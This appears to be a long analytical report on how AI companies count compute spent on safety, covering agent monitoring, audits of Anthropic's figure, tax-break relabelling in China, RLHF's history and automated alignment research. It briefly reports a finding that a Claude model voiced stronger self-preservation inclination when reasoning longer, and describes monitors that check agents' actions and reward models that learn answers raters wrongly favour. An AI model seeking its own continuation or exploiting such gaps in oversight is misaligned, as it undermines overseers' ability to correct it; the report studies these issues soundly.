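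Monitoring alone could make a large difference to Anthropic's count. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any one time. A live monitor checks every action before it runs, and Globaia reports that a second monitor reads everything afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. OpenAI's monitors use roughly a fifth as much compute as the activity they watch. Anthropic's may use much less, but if they used the same proportion, and the monitored agents used a quarter of the research compute, monitoring would take 5 percent of the total, nearly as much as Anthropic's whole safety figure.

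The choice of counting rule can also affect policy advice. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a regulator who wants an AI company to put more compute into safety and must decide whether to take it from customers or from capability research. The model assumes that safety starts at 5 percent of all compute, and Gan cites Anthropic's 6 percent of research compute as a reference point. In the paper's main case, the regulator does better to take compute from customers. If safety starts at 18 percent, the regulator does better to take it from capability research. A company that divided its total compute as Anthropic does and counted safety under the broad rule would report a safety share of about 17 or 18 percent of the total. An economist who used that figure as the starting share could therefore reach the opposite recommendation, even though the company's use of compute had not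 changed.

### Why outsiders cannot audit the figure yet

To check a safety share, an auditor would need a reliable total, a list of jobs that adds up to it, and a written rule for labelling those jobs. The auditor could then test a sample of the labels. The September estimate and the October filing do not provide these, even together. The estimate is a percentage and covers AI research in one week. The filing covers half a year in dollars, and its research figure includes internal use. An outsider can multiply the two figures, as above, but cannot confirm that they describe the same work.

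Safety's share of Anthropic's compute depends on the unit used to measure it. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic runs its work on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD without saying how much of each it uses. These chips differ in speed and price, so the company has to convert them into a common unit before it can calculate a share. Suppose the safety teams use 60 of 1,000 chip-hours, all on chips that cost half as much per hour as the others. Their share is 6 percent in chip-hours but only about 3 percent in dollars. Both figures are correct, so a company could report whichever suited it.

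The filing would not help outsiders much in checking a promise about future compute either. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, Anthropic redacted the total amount it has committed to spend on computing and infrastructure. Reuters reported at least $518 billion over a decade, based on an earlier, confidential prospectus. After the public filing, MarketWatch estimated up to $807 billion, on a different basis. If Anthropic promised safety a share of the compute it had "secured to date", as OpenAI did in 2023, outsiders could not establish the total.

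METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its work, though AI companies have given it access to their models. Globaia reports that the review was also meant to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but that Anthropic dropped this part before METR reached any conclusions about it.

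Globaia gives no reason, and the decision does not show that the 6 percent estimate is wrong. The review lasted about 11 weeks and was mainly about speed, so the two sides may have run out of time, or Anthropic may have considered the data too sensitive. Still, the decision was a missed chance to have someone outside the company test the estimate soon after its publication.

METR's other work at Anthropic suggests a check would be feasible. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's list of the data it received, which included measurements of training compute in many areas and spending on AI agents over time. METR also interviewed about 15 staff. Anthropic evidently keeps detailed records of its compute and is willing to show some of them to outsiders.

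The public can see less of the evidence than METR, the reviewer, could. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose how much access it had received, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could have given others "a roadmap" for going faster.

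His argument is stronger for training methods than for the share of compute spent on safety. A rival would learn little from knowing that 40 units in every 1,000 went to evaluations. A full list of jobs would reveal more, because the experiments' names and sizes could show which ideas the company thinks are promising. Anthropic could publish the totals for each kind of work and the rule it used, and let a reviewer inspect the list in private. It has asked for outside verification and shared definitions across companies, and it plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to its employees'.

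### Counting published research instead

Outsiders cannot see the companies' compute jobs, but they can count what the companies publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026) did this for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to check whether publications matched the common view that Anthropic devotes more of its effort to safety than the other two. Its author believes the safety share should be very high.

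The author collected the titles and dates of 59 posts on OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 on Anthropic's since 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. The author used Gemini, a Google model, to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else, then rounded the safety probability to a yes or a no. For each company, the authorfitted a statistical model, a line of joined straight segments, to these answers to estimate how likely a publication at any given date was to be about safety.

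Contrary to Anthropic's reputation, its safety share fell over the years, which the author called the biggest surprise in the data. OpenAI's share rose, and Google DeepMind's seemed to rise slightly. The author concluded that someone who judged Anthropic and OpenAI only by their recent output might rank them equally.

However, OpenAI's 59 posts come to only about six a year, so in an average year one title changes the raw safety share by roughly 17 percentage points. The fitted line smooths out some of this variation, but a handful of posts can still change its shape. A title is also a poor guide to a project. "Improving the reliability of coding agents" could be a safety paper, a product announcement or both, and the model classified it from the title alone.

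Google DeepMind's index lists research papers, including much scientific work unrelated to its language models, while the other two companies choose what to feature on their blogs. Anthropic publishes many of its safety results on a separate alignment blog, so a count that leaves that blog out will miss safety work. If more of that work moved there over time, the count will show a decline that did not happen.

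A more serious objection is that companies keep most of their capability research secret. They have good commercial reasons to do so, and McCandlish added a safety reason in defending the redactions. Publishing safety research helps rivals less and improves the company's reputation, so companies publish a larger share of it. Suppose a company completes 20 safety projects and 80 capability projects in a year. If it publishes half of the safety projects and an eighth of the capability projects, the public sees ten of each, and safety appears to be 50 percent of the company's research instead of 20 percent.

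The trend can mislead as well. If the same company publishes 20 capability projects the next year because it has more products to sell, the visible safety share falls from a half to a third, although its research has not changed. The person who made the count raised a similar possibility for Anthropic, that the people who work on products such as its coding tool may simply have become more vocal. Successful capability research may be published only after it has lost its commercial value, and some of it may never appear. The delay alone would distort the count for the most recent years, when secrecy matters most.

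Publication counts are an even weaker measure of compute. According to its author, the analysis's biggest fault is that it counts every publication equally, although publications differ a great deal between companies. An essay that needed no chips counts as much as an experiment that needed thousands. A company could therefore publish mostly safety research while spending 6 percent of its research compute on safety. The fall in the safety share of Anthropic's publications also cannot be compared with a change in its safety compute, because the company has counted that compute for only one week.

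## Relabelled research spending under China's tax break

Nobody has measured relabelling inside an AI company, but economists have measured it in corporate tax. Many governments tax companies less if they spend more on research and development, so a company can gain by reporting other spending as research. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses tax returns to estimate how much of the research spending reported by Chinese manufacturers was really other spending.

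### The value of crossing a threshold

China's InnoCom programme gives approved high-tech companies a corporate tax rate of 15 percent. Other Chinese-owned companies paid 33 percent until 2008, when a reform cut the standard rate to 25 percent. To qualify, a company must spend a minimum share of its sales on research. Before the reform, the minimum was 5 percent for every company. The reform changed it to 6 percent for small companies, 4 percent for medium-sized ones and 3 percent for large ones (those with annual sales above 200 million yuan, or about $30 million). Companies also have to apply, pass a special audit and meet other conditions, such as earning 60 percent of their sales from high-tech products.

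The lower rate applies to the company's whole profit, so a company just below the research spending threshold can save a lot by reaching it. Suppose a company has sales of 1 billion yuan and a taxable profit of 100 million, and meets the other conditions. To qualify, it needs to spend 30 million yuan on research. If it reports 29 million, it owes 25 million in tax. If it moves 1 million yuan of office costs into the research category, it reports 30 million and owes only 15 million. This saves 10 million yuan without changing the company's total spending or profit, and moving a second million would save nothing more.

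### What happened to office costs

Chen and colleagues had returns from about 300,000 manufacturers a year for 2008 to 2011, about 8 percent of which reported any research. They counted how many companies reported each level of research spending as a share of sales. Without a tax break, the count should change smoothly from one level to the next. Instead, small companies bunched at their threshold of 6 percent, medium-sized ones at 4 percent and large ones at 3 percent. No group bunched at another group's threshold. Before the reform, companies bunched at 5 percent. Large foreign-owned companies, which already paid low tax rates, did not bunch then, but they began to bunch at 3 percent once the reform ended their special rates.

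Bunching doesn't prove relabelling, because a company can also reach a threshold by hiring engineers. Chinese accounting puts research under administrative expenses, alongside office salaries, business travel and equipment. The evidence for relabelling is that these other administrative costs dropped abruptly at each threshold. A company that hires more engineers has no particular reason to cut its travel budget just as its research reaches 3 percent of sales.

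| Annual sales | Research needed, as share of sales | Average rise in reported research near the threshold, 2011 | Drop in other administrative costs at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 million yuan | 6% | 10% | 1.4% of sales |
| 50 to 200 million yuan | 4% | 17% | 1.3% of sales |
| Over 200 million yuan | 3% | 25% | 0.8% of sales |

For large companies, the drop equalled about 26 percent of the research spending they needed to qualify. Chen and colleagues also checked whether companies understated their sales to make their research share look bigger, or overstated them to reach a size group with a lower threshold. They found no sign of either in the returns. Inventing expenses would have been difficult, because the tax authority keeps invoices from both sides of a transaction.

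Part of the drop may be innocent. Some companies may really have moved money from administration to research, or begun to count research they had previously overlooked. When Chen and colleagues assumed that a quarter of the drop was innocent, their other results hardly changed. A much larger innocent share would weaken the case for relabelling, and tax returns can't show how employees spent their time.

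### A quarter of the total, but how much of the increase?

To estimate relabelling, Chen and colleagues built a model in which each company weighs the cost and benefits of real research against the risk of relabelling. They adjusted it until it reproduced the patterns among large companies, which account for more than 80 percent of research spending. In the model, relabelling makes up an average of 24.2 percent of the research spending reported by companies that respond to the tax break. The share is below 4.3 percent for a tenth of these companies and above 42.3 percent for another tenth.

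The 24.2 percent is a share of all the research these companies reported, not of the increase that the tax break produced. In a VoxEU column about a 2018 version of the study, the same economists said that relabelling accounted for about 30 percent of the increase. In an online appendix to the published version, Chen and colleagues calculate that reported research rose by 2 percent for every 1 percent fall in its cost to the company, but real research rose by only about 1.3 percent. That would make relabelling about a third of the increase.

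The main model implies a larger share for the companies that responded. Suppose the company with 1 billion yuan in sales now reports exactly 30 million yuan of research. If 24.2 percent of that is relabelled, about 22.7 million is real. The median company in the model raised its real research by 16.4 percent, so at that rate this one would have spent about 19.5 million without the tax break. Relabelling therefore accounts for 7.3 million of the 10.5 million increase in reported research, or about 70 percent. An official relying on the company's reports would think its research had grown by more than half, although it had really grown by about a sixth. These figures are rough because they combine an average with a median.

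The tax break did produce some real research. Chen and colleagues estimate in the appendix that it raised the productivity of large companies near the threshold by 1.2 percent between 2009 and 2011. A target can lead to both relabelling and real work, often in the same company.

### When relabelling pays

In the model, the expected cost of relabelling depends on how likely a company is to get caught and on the punishment. In a simpler version of this reasoning, let v be the extra value to a company of moving one unit of spending into the favoured category, p the chance of getting caught, and F the total cost if caught, including any repayment of v. The company's expected gain from relabelling is v − pF, so F must be greater than v/p to deter it.

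If v is 100 and the company has a 5 percent chance of getting caught, F must exceed 2,000. If the chance is 40 percent, F must exceed 250. When the company has to repay the 100, the fine itself must exceed 1,900 at a 5 percent chance and 150 at a 40 percent chance.

A company that mislabels its spending is caught only if someone checks the claim and can show that the label is wrong. If a tax office audits one company in ten and can disprove half of the false labels it examines, a false label has a 5 percent chance of being caught. If the office audits eight in ten, the chance rises to 40 percent. But if the category is so vague that an auditor can disprove only one false label in 20, the chance is only 5 percent even when the office audits every company.

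The condition assumes that companies feel no reluctance to mislead and care only about the average outcome. It also treats every unit as equally risky, whereas in the model the risk rises from low to high as the exaggeration grows. This rising risk helps explain why companies mixed real research with relabelling.

A larger reward encourages more relabelling. Chen and colleagues simulated a version of the programme with a 6 percent threshold for large companies. When they lowered the special tax rate from 21 to 10 percent, the relabelled share of reported research rose by almost ten percentage points.

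They also compared InnoCom with an ordinary tax credit, which rewards any company that does more research than before. For each scheme, they measured the ratio of tax revenue lost to the increase in real research. If relabelling carried the same risk under both schemes, companies would not relabel under the credit, and its ratio would be 0.15, against 2.5 for InnoCom, making the credit much cheaper. But the tax office would have to watch far more companies under a credit, so relabelling would be less risky for each of them. If companies then relabelled 24 percent of their research, the credit's ratio would rise to 4.13, making it more expensive than InnoCom.

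### Random checks in the United Kingdom

British companies can also claim tax relief for research, and they decide which costs to include. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, first estimated that error and fraud in these claims cost £338 million in 2020–21. After HMRC examined a random sample of claims, the estimate for that year rose to £1.13 billion, according to TaxWatch's *Around £1bn per year lost to fraud and error* (2023). In the scheme for small and medium-sized companies, the estimated rate of error and fraud rose from 5.5 to 24.4 percent. The claims had not changed, so the whole increase came from better checking.

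HMRC's 2023 report, quoted in the blog post *Error and fraud in R&D tax credits* (2026), found at least some non-compliance in around half of all claims. The post also cites a case involving research credits for footballers' wages. The Chartered Institute of Taxation's *Action on R&D error and fraud vital* notes that fewer than 10 percent of the claims in the random checks indicated fraud, and concludes that most non-compliance was error. HMRC's figures cover every kind of wrong claim, not just relabelling, but they suggest that a company can misclassify a lot of spending without intending to cheat.

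The error and fraud rate has since fallen, from 17.6 percent of the reliefs' cost in 2021–22 to 9.9 percent the next year, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (2025). HMRC's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) put it at 6.4 percent, or £493 million, for 2023–24. HMRC attributes the fall to changes in law and enforcement, notably a 2023 rule requiring companies to claim digitally and give more information. It also changed how it estimates errors in large companies' claims, so the latest figure may not be fully comparable with earlier ones.

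TaxWatch's *The SME R&D tax relief scheme* describes concerns that HMRC's stricter checks have led it to refuse many legitimate claims and may be putting honest companies off claiming. Despite the improvement, the government's auditor qualified his opinion on HMRC's 2025–26 accounts, partly because of error and fraud in research reliefs, the National Audit Office reported.

### How far the comparison holds for safety compute

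Like a taxpayer, an AI company classifies its own spending, but it also chooses its own attribution rule, which a taxpayer can't do. Its categories are at least as vague as the tax break's. An auditor with the receipts could probably show that a business trip was not research. But a job like the coding run serves both safety and the product, so an auditor could have every record and still be unable to prove that the safety label was false.

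The method that exposed relabelling in China would be hard to repeat with AI companies, because it relied on companies reporting both the category that gained spending and the one that lost it. If an AI company's safety share rose from 6 to 10 percent in the same quarter that its reliability training fell from 10 to 6 percent, an outsider would have good reason to ask whether the company had just relabelled the work. Anthropic has published only the safety share, so outsiders couldn't see a matching fall elsewhere.

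An AI company that volunteers a safety figure also has much less reason to relabel spending than a Chinese manufacturer did. The manufacturer could calculate its tax saving to the yuan, while the AI company gains mainly in reputation and gets no particular benefit from passing 6 or 10 percent.

The incentive to relabel would be stronger if a company had to devote a certain share of its compute to safety to comply with a law or get permission to continue training. Relabelling would then save it from taking compute away from other work. One percent of Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 was about $59 million. If the chance of detection were 5 percent, getting caught would have to cost a company about $1.2 billion to deter it from relabelling that much. If the chance were 40 percent, about $150 million would be enough.

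A tax authority that catches a company relabelling its spending can demand its money back and add a fine. It is harder to say what would happen to an AI company caught exaggerating a voluntary safety figure. It would face bad publicity and perhaps resignations, and investors might sue if they had relied on the figure.

Staff could make detection more likely, because researchers know what their experiments are for and those who chose to work on safety may object when a manager labels other work as safety. But Kahn's sources on OpenAI's Superalignment team spoke only anonymously and after the team had broken up. Staff are also unlikely to report a label they believe is accurate, and a manager who needs to show more safety spending will have no reason to correct them.

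In the model of Chinese companies, those with few good research opportunities relabelled the largest share, because they found it hardest to expand real research. An AI company could be in a similar position if it had to raise its safety share quickly. Suppose it must go from 60 to 100 units of safety compute within three months, but its researchers have worthwhile experiments ready for only 15 more. It can miss the target, waste 25 units on poor experiments, or look through its existing work for 25 units it could plausibly call safety. Relabelling would do the company the least harm, unless it had more time to hire researchers and plan better experiments.

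## Learning from human feedback, an alignment method that became a product

A safety label that is accurate when a company applies it can become misleading a few years later, even if the work stays the same. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known example. Researchers who worried about advanced AI developed it to make AI systems do what people want, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT.

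### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model starts by learning to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, a stage called pretraining. This teaches it to continue text, which isn't the same as doing what a user asks. In an example from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), someone asked OpenAI's GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, and GPT-3 replied with more requests for stories.

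Ouyang's team used three steps to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers trained the model to imitate those answers.

The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request from best to worst. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs, each with a winner and a loser. The researchers used these pairs to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score r. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

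P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 percent. A lead of one point makes it 73 percent, and a lead of two points makes it 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the contractors' choices as closely as possible.

In the third step, the language model answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. Nobody has to read these answers, so rankings for about 33,000 requests can guide much more training. A penalty for moving too far from the model produced in the first step discourages strange text that happens to score well.

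The quality of the scores limits the quality of the result. The contractors agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time, and a model can learn to give answers that they score highly but that are wrong in ways they don't notice. This problem gets worse as models become more capable than the people judging them, which is why OpenAI created its Superalignment team.

### How a research project became ChatGPT

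Early work on learning from human feedback had little to do with products. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explains that he worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 because the simplest plausible plans he saw for controlling advanced AI all involved training systems on people's judgments of their actions. He expected simple versions to fail once people could no longer evaluate those actions, and he wanted to study remedies, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. But most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so he first had to show that it could work.

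In 2017, he and his colleagues used the method on simulated robots and Atari games. A team at OpenAI then applied it to language models, completing its first project in 2019 and a system for summarising text a year later. Some members began adapting the method for OpenAI's commercial models. Their effort became a separate team and led to InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues described in March 2022. ChatGPT followed in November. By January 2023 it had about 100 million monthly users, according to a UBS estimate that a commenter quoted below *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

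*InstructionCP* (2024) describes several alternatives to the original method that do without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, for example, trains the language model directly on the pairs of answers that people have compared, and another variant requires only a judgement of whether a single answer is desirable. Developers also use rewards that require no human judge, such as whether a program passes its tests. AI companies disclose too little about their latest models to show how much of the training still depends on people's comparisons.

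### What less than 2 percent more compute bought

The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from GPT-3, which had the same basic design but 175 billion parameters. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors chose InstructGPT's answer about 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3 was given a few worked examples.

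The larger InstructGPT model needed 4.9 petaflop/s-days of compute for the imitation step and 60 for the reinforcement learning. (A petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs a quadrillion operations a second.) Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640, so the two steps added about 1.8 percent. These figures leave out experiments and the contractors' pay, although Ouyang and colleagues report that the whole effort cost a fraction of what GPT-3 did. The smaller model would have needed far less compute. It was much cheaper to use, because the cost of running a model rises roughly in proportion to its size.

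The paper concludes that spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers wanted done. The same results would have justified that spending on commercial grounds alone.

The safety gains were less consistent. On tasks where the model was supposed to rely only on a given text, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. When told to be respectful, it produced about 25 percent fewer toxic answers than GPT-3, but this advantage disappeared without the instruction. When told to be toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. It was also no less biased than GPT-3. According to the paper, the model's greatest limitation may be its tendency to follow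 harmful instructions.

The clearest gain was in following instructions, which counts as alignment and is also what customers pay for. The researchers wanted the method to be commercially attractive, so they tried to avoid an "alignment tax", a loss of performance that a company must accept in return for a better-aligned model. They argued that companies might not adopt a method with a high tax. Their first version did worse than GPT-3 on some standard language tests, but they recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original pretraining into the later stage.

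### How long it should have counted as safety compute

In early 2022, an accountant at OpenAI could have classified those 65 petaflop/s-days as safety or capability research, depending on the rule. The compute would have counted as safety under a rule based on teams, because the project belonged to OpenAI's Alignment team. It would also have counted as safety under a rule based on purpose, since Ouyang and colleagues distinguish their work in a footnote from the common practice of tuning a model with human data to suit one company's needs. But a product team could have launched the same run with the same settings. Most of the compute would have counted as capability research under a rule based on results, and probably also under Anthropic's rule for mixed work.

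The right way to classify compute spent on learning from human feedback changed over time. In 2017, no product team was asking for the method, and the compute used on simulated robots produced knowledge about controlling AI systems that hardly anyone else was paying for. It was right to count that compute as safety, even though the method later made money.

By March 2022, OpenAI was training on customer requests and had evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) helped customers more than a hundredfold increase in model size. It therefore knew the method's commercial value months before it released ChatGPT. From then on, using RLHF to train the next model was product development. Studying how RLHF fails could still count as safety research, because a product team has less reason to look for answers that users like but shouldn't trust.

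Changing the 2017 entry retroactively would be a mistake, because a company can't label its compute in the year it spends it if the label depends on what later becomes of the research. But always counting RLHF as safety would be worse. If OpenAI had done that for every model, nearly 2 percent of each release's training compute would have counted as safety, and the amount would have grown with the models, as it does with monitoring.

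A company could avoid both errors by reapplying the unfunded-research rule every year. It would also need to publish how much compute it had moved out of the safety category, so that outsiders didn't mistake the drop in reported safety compute for a cut.

### Whether the research sped up commercial AI

Critics of RLHF research worry more about its effect on the pace of AI than about how its costs are accounted for. They argue that GPT-3 was already impressive but hard to turn into a public product, because a chatbot that occasionally says something appalling can embarrass its maker. Human feedback gave developers a flexible way to suppress such answers. ChatGPT then set off a race between Google and Microsoft.

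A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* guessed that ChatGPT had drawn roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI, and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect. The commenter added that Anthropic, where many of the same people worked, was the only other capability-focused lab that had set up its own RLHF process. If that is right, safety researchers removed a commercial obstacle that the rest of the industry had left in place. Some critics add that companies would eventually have had to work out RLHF for their products, so safety researchers could have left it to them and studied the problems it doesn't solve.

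Christiano thinks safety research needed RLHF early. Researchers learn more about how training on human judgments might go wrong by building and studying such a system than by arguing about it, and more ambitious proposals, including debate, use many of the same parts. He thinks the work sped up AI only slightly, because few people did it, they weren't trying to accelerate progress, and companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered to their business. Training a model to imitate good answers might also have worked nearly as well. He guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He also argues that without RLHF, people would have underestimated these models for longer, and progress would have come in a more sudden jump.

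Once the two sides compared numbers, they disagreed less than they had seemed to. The commenter guessed that total investment in AI was $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so the extra $10 billion was 2 to 5 percent of the total. Christiano guessed that advanced AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT, while the commenter guessed 8 to 16 weeks.

Another commenter argued to Christiano that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by speeding up capabilities. He replied that most research matters because it makes something happen sooner. He is right, but this applies to harms as well as benefits. If OpenAI's researchers brought RLHF forward by two years, they gave safety researchers two more years to study it and companies up to two more years to sell it. If he discounts the commercial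 effect because others would soon have caught up, he has to discount the safety benefit too.

His better answer is that the early years were worth more to safety than to business, because the work began before RLHF mattered commercially. But he concedes that most of the methods meant to build on RLHF didn't work well with GPT-3. He had expected debate to become interesting with much smaller models and was off by a factor of about 100. He thinks the most compelling argument against the value of the early work is therefore that safety researchers could have waited for companies to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime.

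The evidence on how much RLHF added to the product is thin. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers that human reviewers had rated highest. It trained the successor, text-davinci-003, by reinforcement learning against a reward model. According to Christiano, side-by-side comparisons suggested a real but modest improvement. However, both models learned from human ratings, so the comparison tests only the reinforcement learning, and OpenAI may have made other changes between the two.

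The commenter who estimated the $10 billion pointed instead to Sydney, the aggressive chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. If Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, as some suspected, then RLHF may have been what made a chatbot usable as a product rather than embarrassing to its maker. But this was a guess, and others replied that Microsoft may simply have done the training badly.

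The modest improvement and the Sydney episode are compatible. RLHF could improve the average answer only slightly and still prevent most of the terrible ones, which matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to release a chatbot.

A fair test would give two teams the same pretrained model and the same budget, with one team using only imitation and the other using RLHF. Judges would compare the two models' ordinary answers and the worst answers hostile users could get from them. If imitation did nearly as well on both, the critics' argument would be much weaker. Finding out how soon others would have developed RLHF would require the plans made between 2020 and 2022 by companies without ties to OpenAI's safety researchers. The safety benefit depends on which later findings needed RLHF before those companies would have developed it.

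Christiano does not think improving RLHF is automatically safety work. He wants researchers to justify each project by arguing that it addresses an important failure. The same standard would suit a safety budget.

### The fellowship dispute

A smaller dispute began in August 2025 over the Anthropic Fellows Program, in which Anthropic funds and mentors engineers and researchers to work on its AI safety priorities. A critic on an online forum objected that two papers from the latest round were not mainly about safety.

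In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which models do worse the longer they reason. In one task, they told the model that it had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits it had. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned little or not at all, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 percent when it reasoned at length. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 to 30 percent.

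The paper argues that these failures matter for alignment because current training may encourage models to use extra reasoning badly. It also reports that Claude Sonnet 4 expressed a stronger inclination towards self-preservation when it reasoned for longer. But the main experiments concern counting, prediction and logic puzzles. In a summary on its alignment blog, Anthropic called for work on how models allocate their reasoning, resist irrelevant information and stay aligned. A product team would also fund the first two. Still, the paper identifies faults but does not improve any model, so it is not capability research in the way InstructGPT was.

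The second paper, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), is harder to classify as safety work. Its method has a model label its own training data. In one version, the model first labels a set of questions, which the researchers divide into groups. They train the model on all the groups but one, have it relabel the group they left out, correct any contradictions, and repeat this with the other groups. The labels gradually become easier to predict from one another. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that the approach has matched training on correct labels.

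Defenders describe this as research on supervising models whose work people can't judge, which is where RLHF is weakest. The critic replied that a model can be perfectly consistent and still have the wrong goals, and that a way to train models without human labels is among the most useful discoveries a capability researcher could make. The critic also thought the paper's tests barely measured safety. TruthfulQA mostly measures a model's factual knowledge, and Alpaca, which the paper used to test helpfulness and harmlessness, consists almost entirely of innocent requests, such as one for a sudoku puzzle.

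The objection about consistency may be too strong. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* explains that such methods favour answers that are jointly likely under the pretrained model, so its training text helps determine which consistent set of answers is chosen. This makes the labels less arbitrary, but it doesn't show that they would be right on questions where human writing offers little guidance.

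Some called the fellowship's work safetywashing, though the first person to use the word later added that the researchers had not intended it. Two papers from one round are too few to show that the programme was moving towards capability research.

### The argument from relative size

One defender granted that a sixth of the fellowship's projects were not mainly about safety and that another sixth served both purposes. He considered this a good ratio, because research often doesn't go as planned and a few successes account for most of its value. He also argued that the world invests about 30 times as much in AI capabilities as in safety, so spillover from safety research is not one of the field's biggest problems.

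This is mostly right as a claim about total progress. Suppose the world spends 30 units on capabilities and one on safety. If a sixth of the safety unit goes to capability work that is as productive as the rest, capability spending rises by about half a percent. Even if all of it went to capability work, the increase would be only 3.3 percent.

But the argument has no bearing on whether a safety budget buys safety. Losing the same sixth of all safety spending raises the ratio of capability to safety spending from 30 to 1 to about 36 to 1. When safety spending is scarcer, its spillover adds less to capabilities, but each lost unit matters more to safety. A sponsor who pays for six safety projects and receives five has lost a sixth of the budget, however much others spend on capabilities.

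The argument also assumes that safety researchers produce about as much capability progress per dollar as anyone else. Christiano makes a similar argument based on the small number of safety researchers, but allows that the details of a particular case can overturn it. RLHF may be such a case, since a small alignment team used less than 2 percent of GPT-3's pretraining compute and helped customers more than a hundredfold increase in model size did. If most of the value of research comes from a few successes, most of the spillover into capabilities may too.

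The 30 to 1 figure is rough. Anthropic's estimate that safety takes 6 percent of its research compute implies a ratio of about 16 to 1 within that company. The defender also said he would feel differently during a ten-year pause that banned capability research. The sixth of safety spending that went to capability work would then be the only capability research still under way.

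## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

OpenAI closed its Superalignment team before the team could build its automated alignment researcher. Anthropic tried a small version of the plan in April 2026, in a study co-authored by Jan Leike, and a second study followed in August. In both, agents based on Claude proposed training methods, tested them and kept whatever raised a score that people had chosen beforehand. An agent got the same credit whether its method made a model safer or just more capable, so the choice of score largely determined whether the compute went to safety or capability research.

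### A weak teacher and a strong student

The April study concerns weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The weak model represents humans, and the stronger one represents a future system smarter than humans. The Superalignment team introduced the problem in its December 2023 paper.

In the main task, the models predicted which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. The teacher labelled the training examples, making many mistakes, and the student was trained on those labels. A student that copies its teacher also copies the mistakes. But a strong model has already learned a good deal in pretraining, so it may infer the intended task and be more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

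The researchers measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when trained on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the ceiling is 80 percent, a student that reaches 64.6 percent has a PGR of 0.23, and one that reaches 79.4 percent has a PGR of 0.97. A student that does worse than its teacher has a negative PGR.

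The two models stay the same throughout, so nobody can raise the PGR by using a bigger model. This makes the PGR a better safety measure than many. But it doesn't show how large the gap is, and recovering nearly all of a one-point gap would matter less than recovering half of a 20-point one.

### Nine agents and two researchers

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two of its authors spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, working a total of 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent had its own workspace, a forum where it could read the others' findings, and access to a server that scored its predictions. Anthropic gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data.

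Some of the winning ideas are simple. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes one that reached 0.68 by training the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher is most confident, then on all of them in smaller steps. Another, which reached 0.75, favours examples that have the same label as their neighbours in the strong model's internal representations. If the teacher calls one answer better but prefers the opposite in most similar cases, the label is probably a mistake. Both methods use the strong model's existing knowledge to make up for the teacher's errors.

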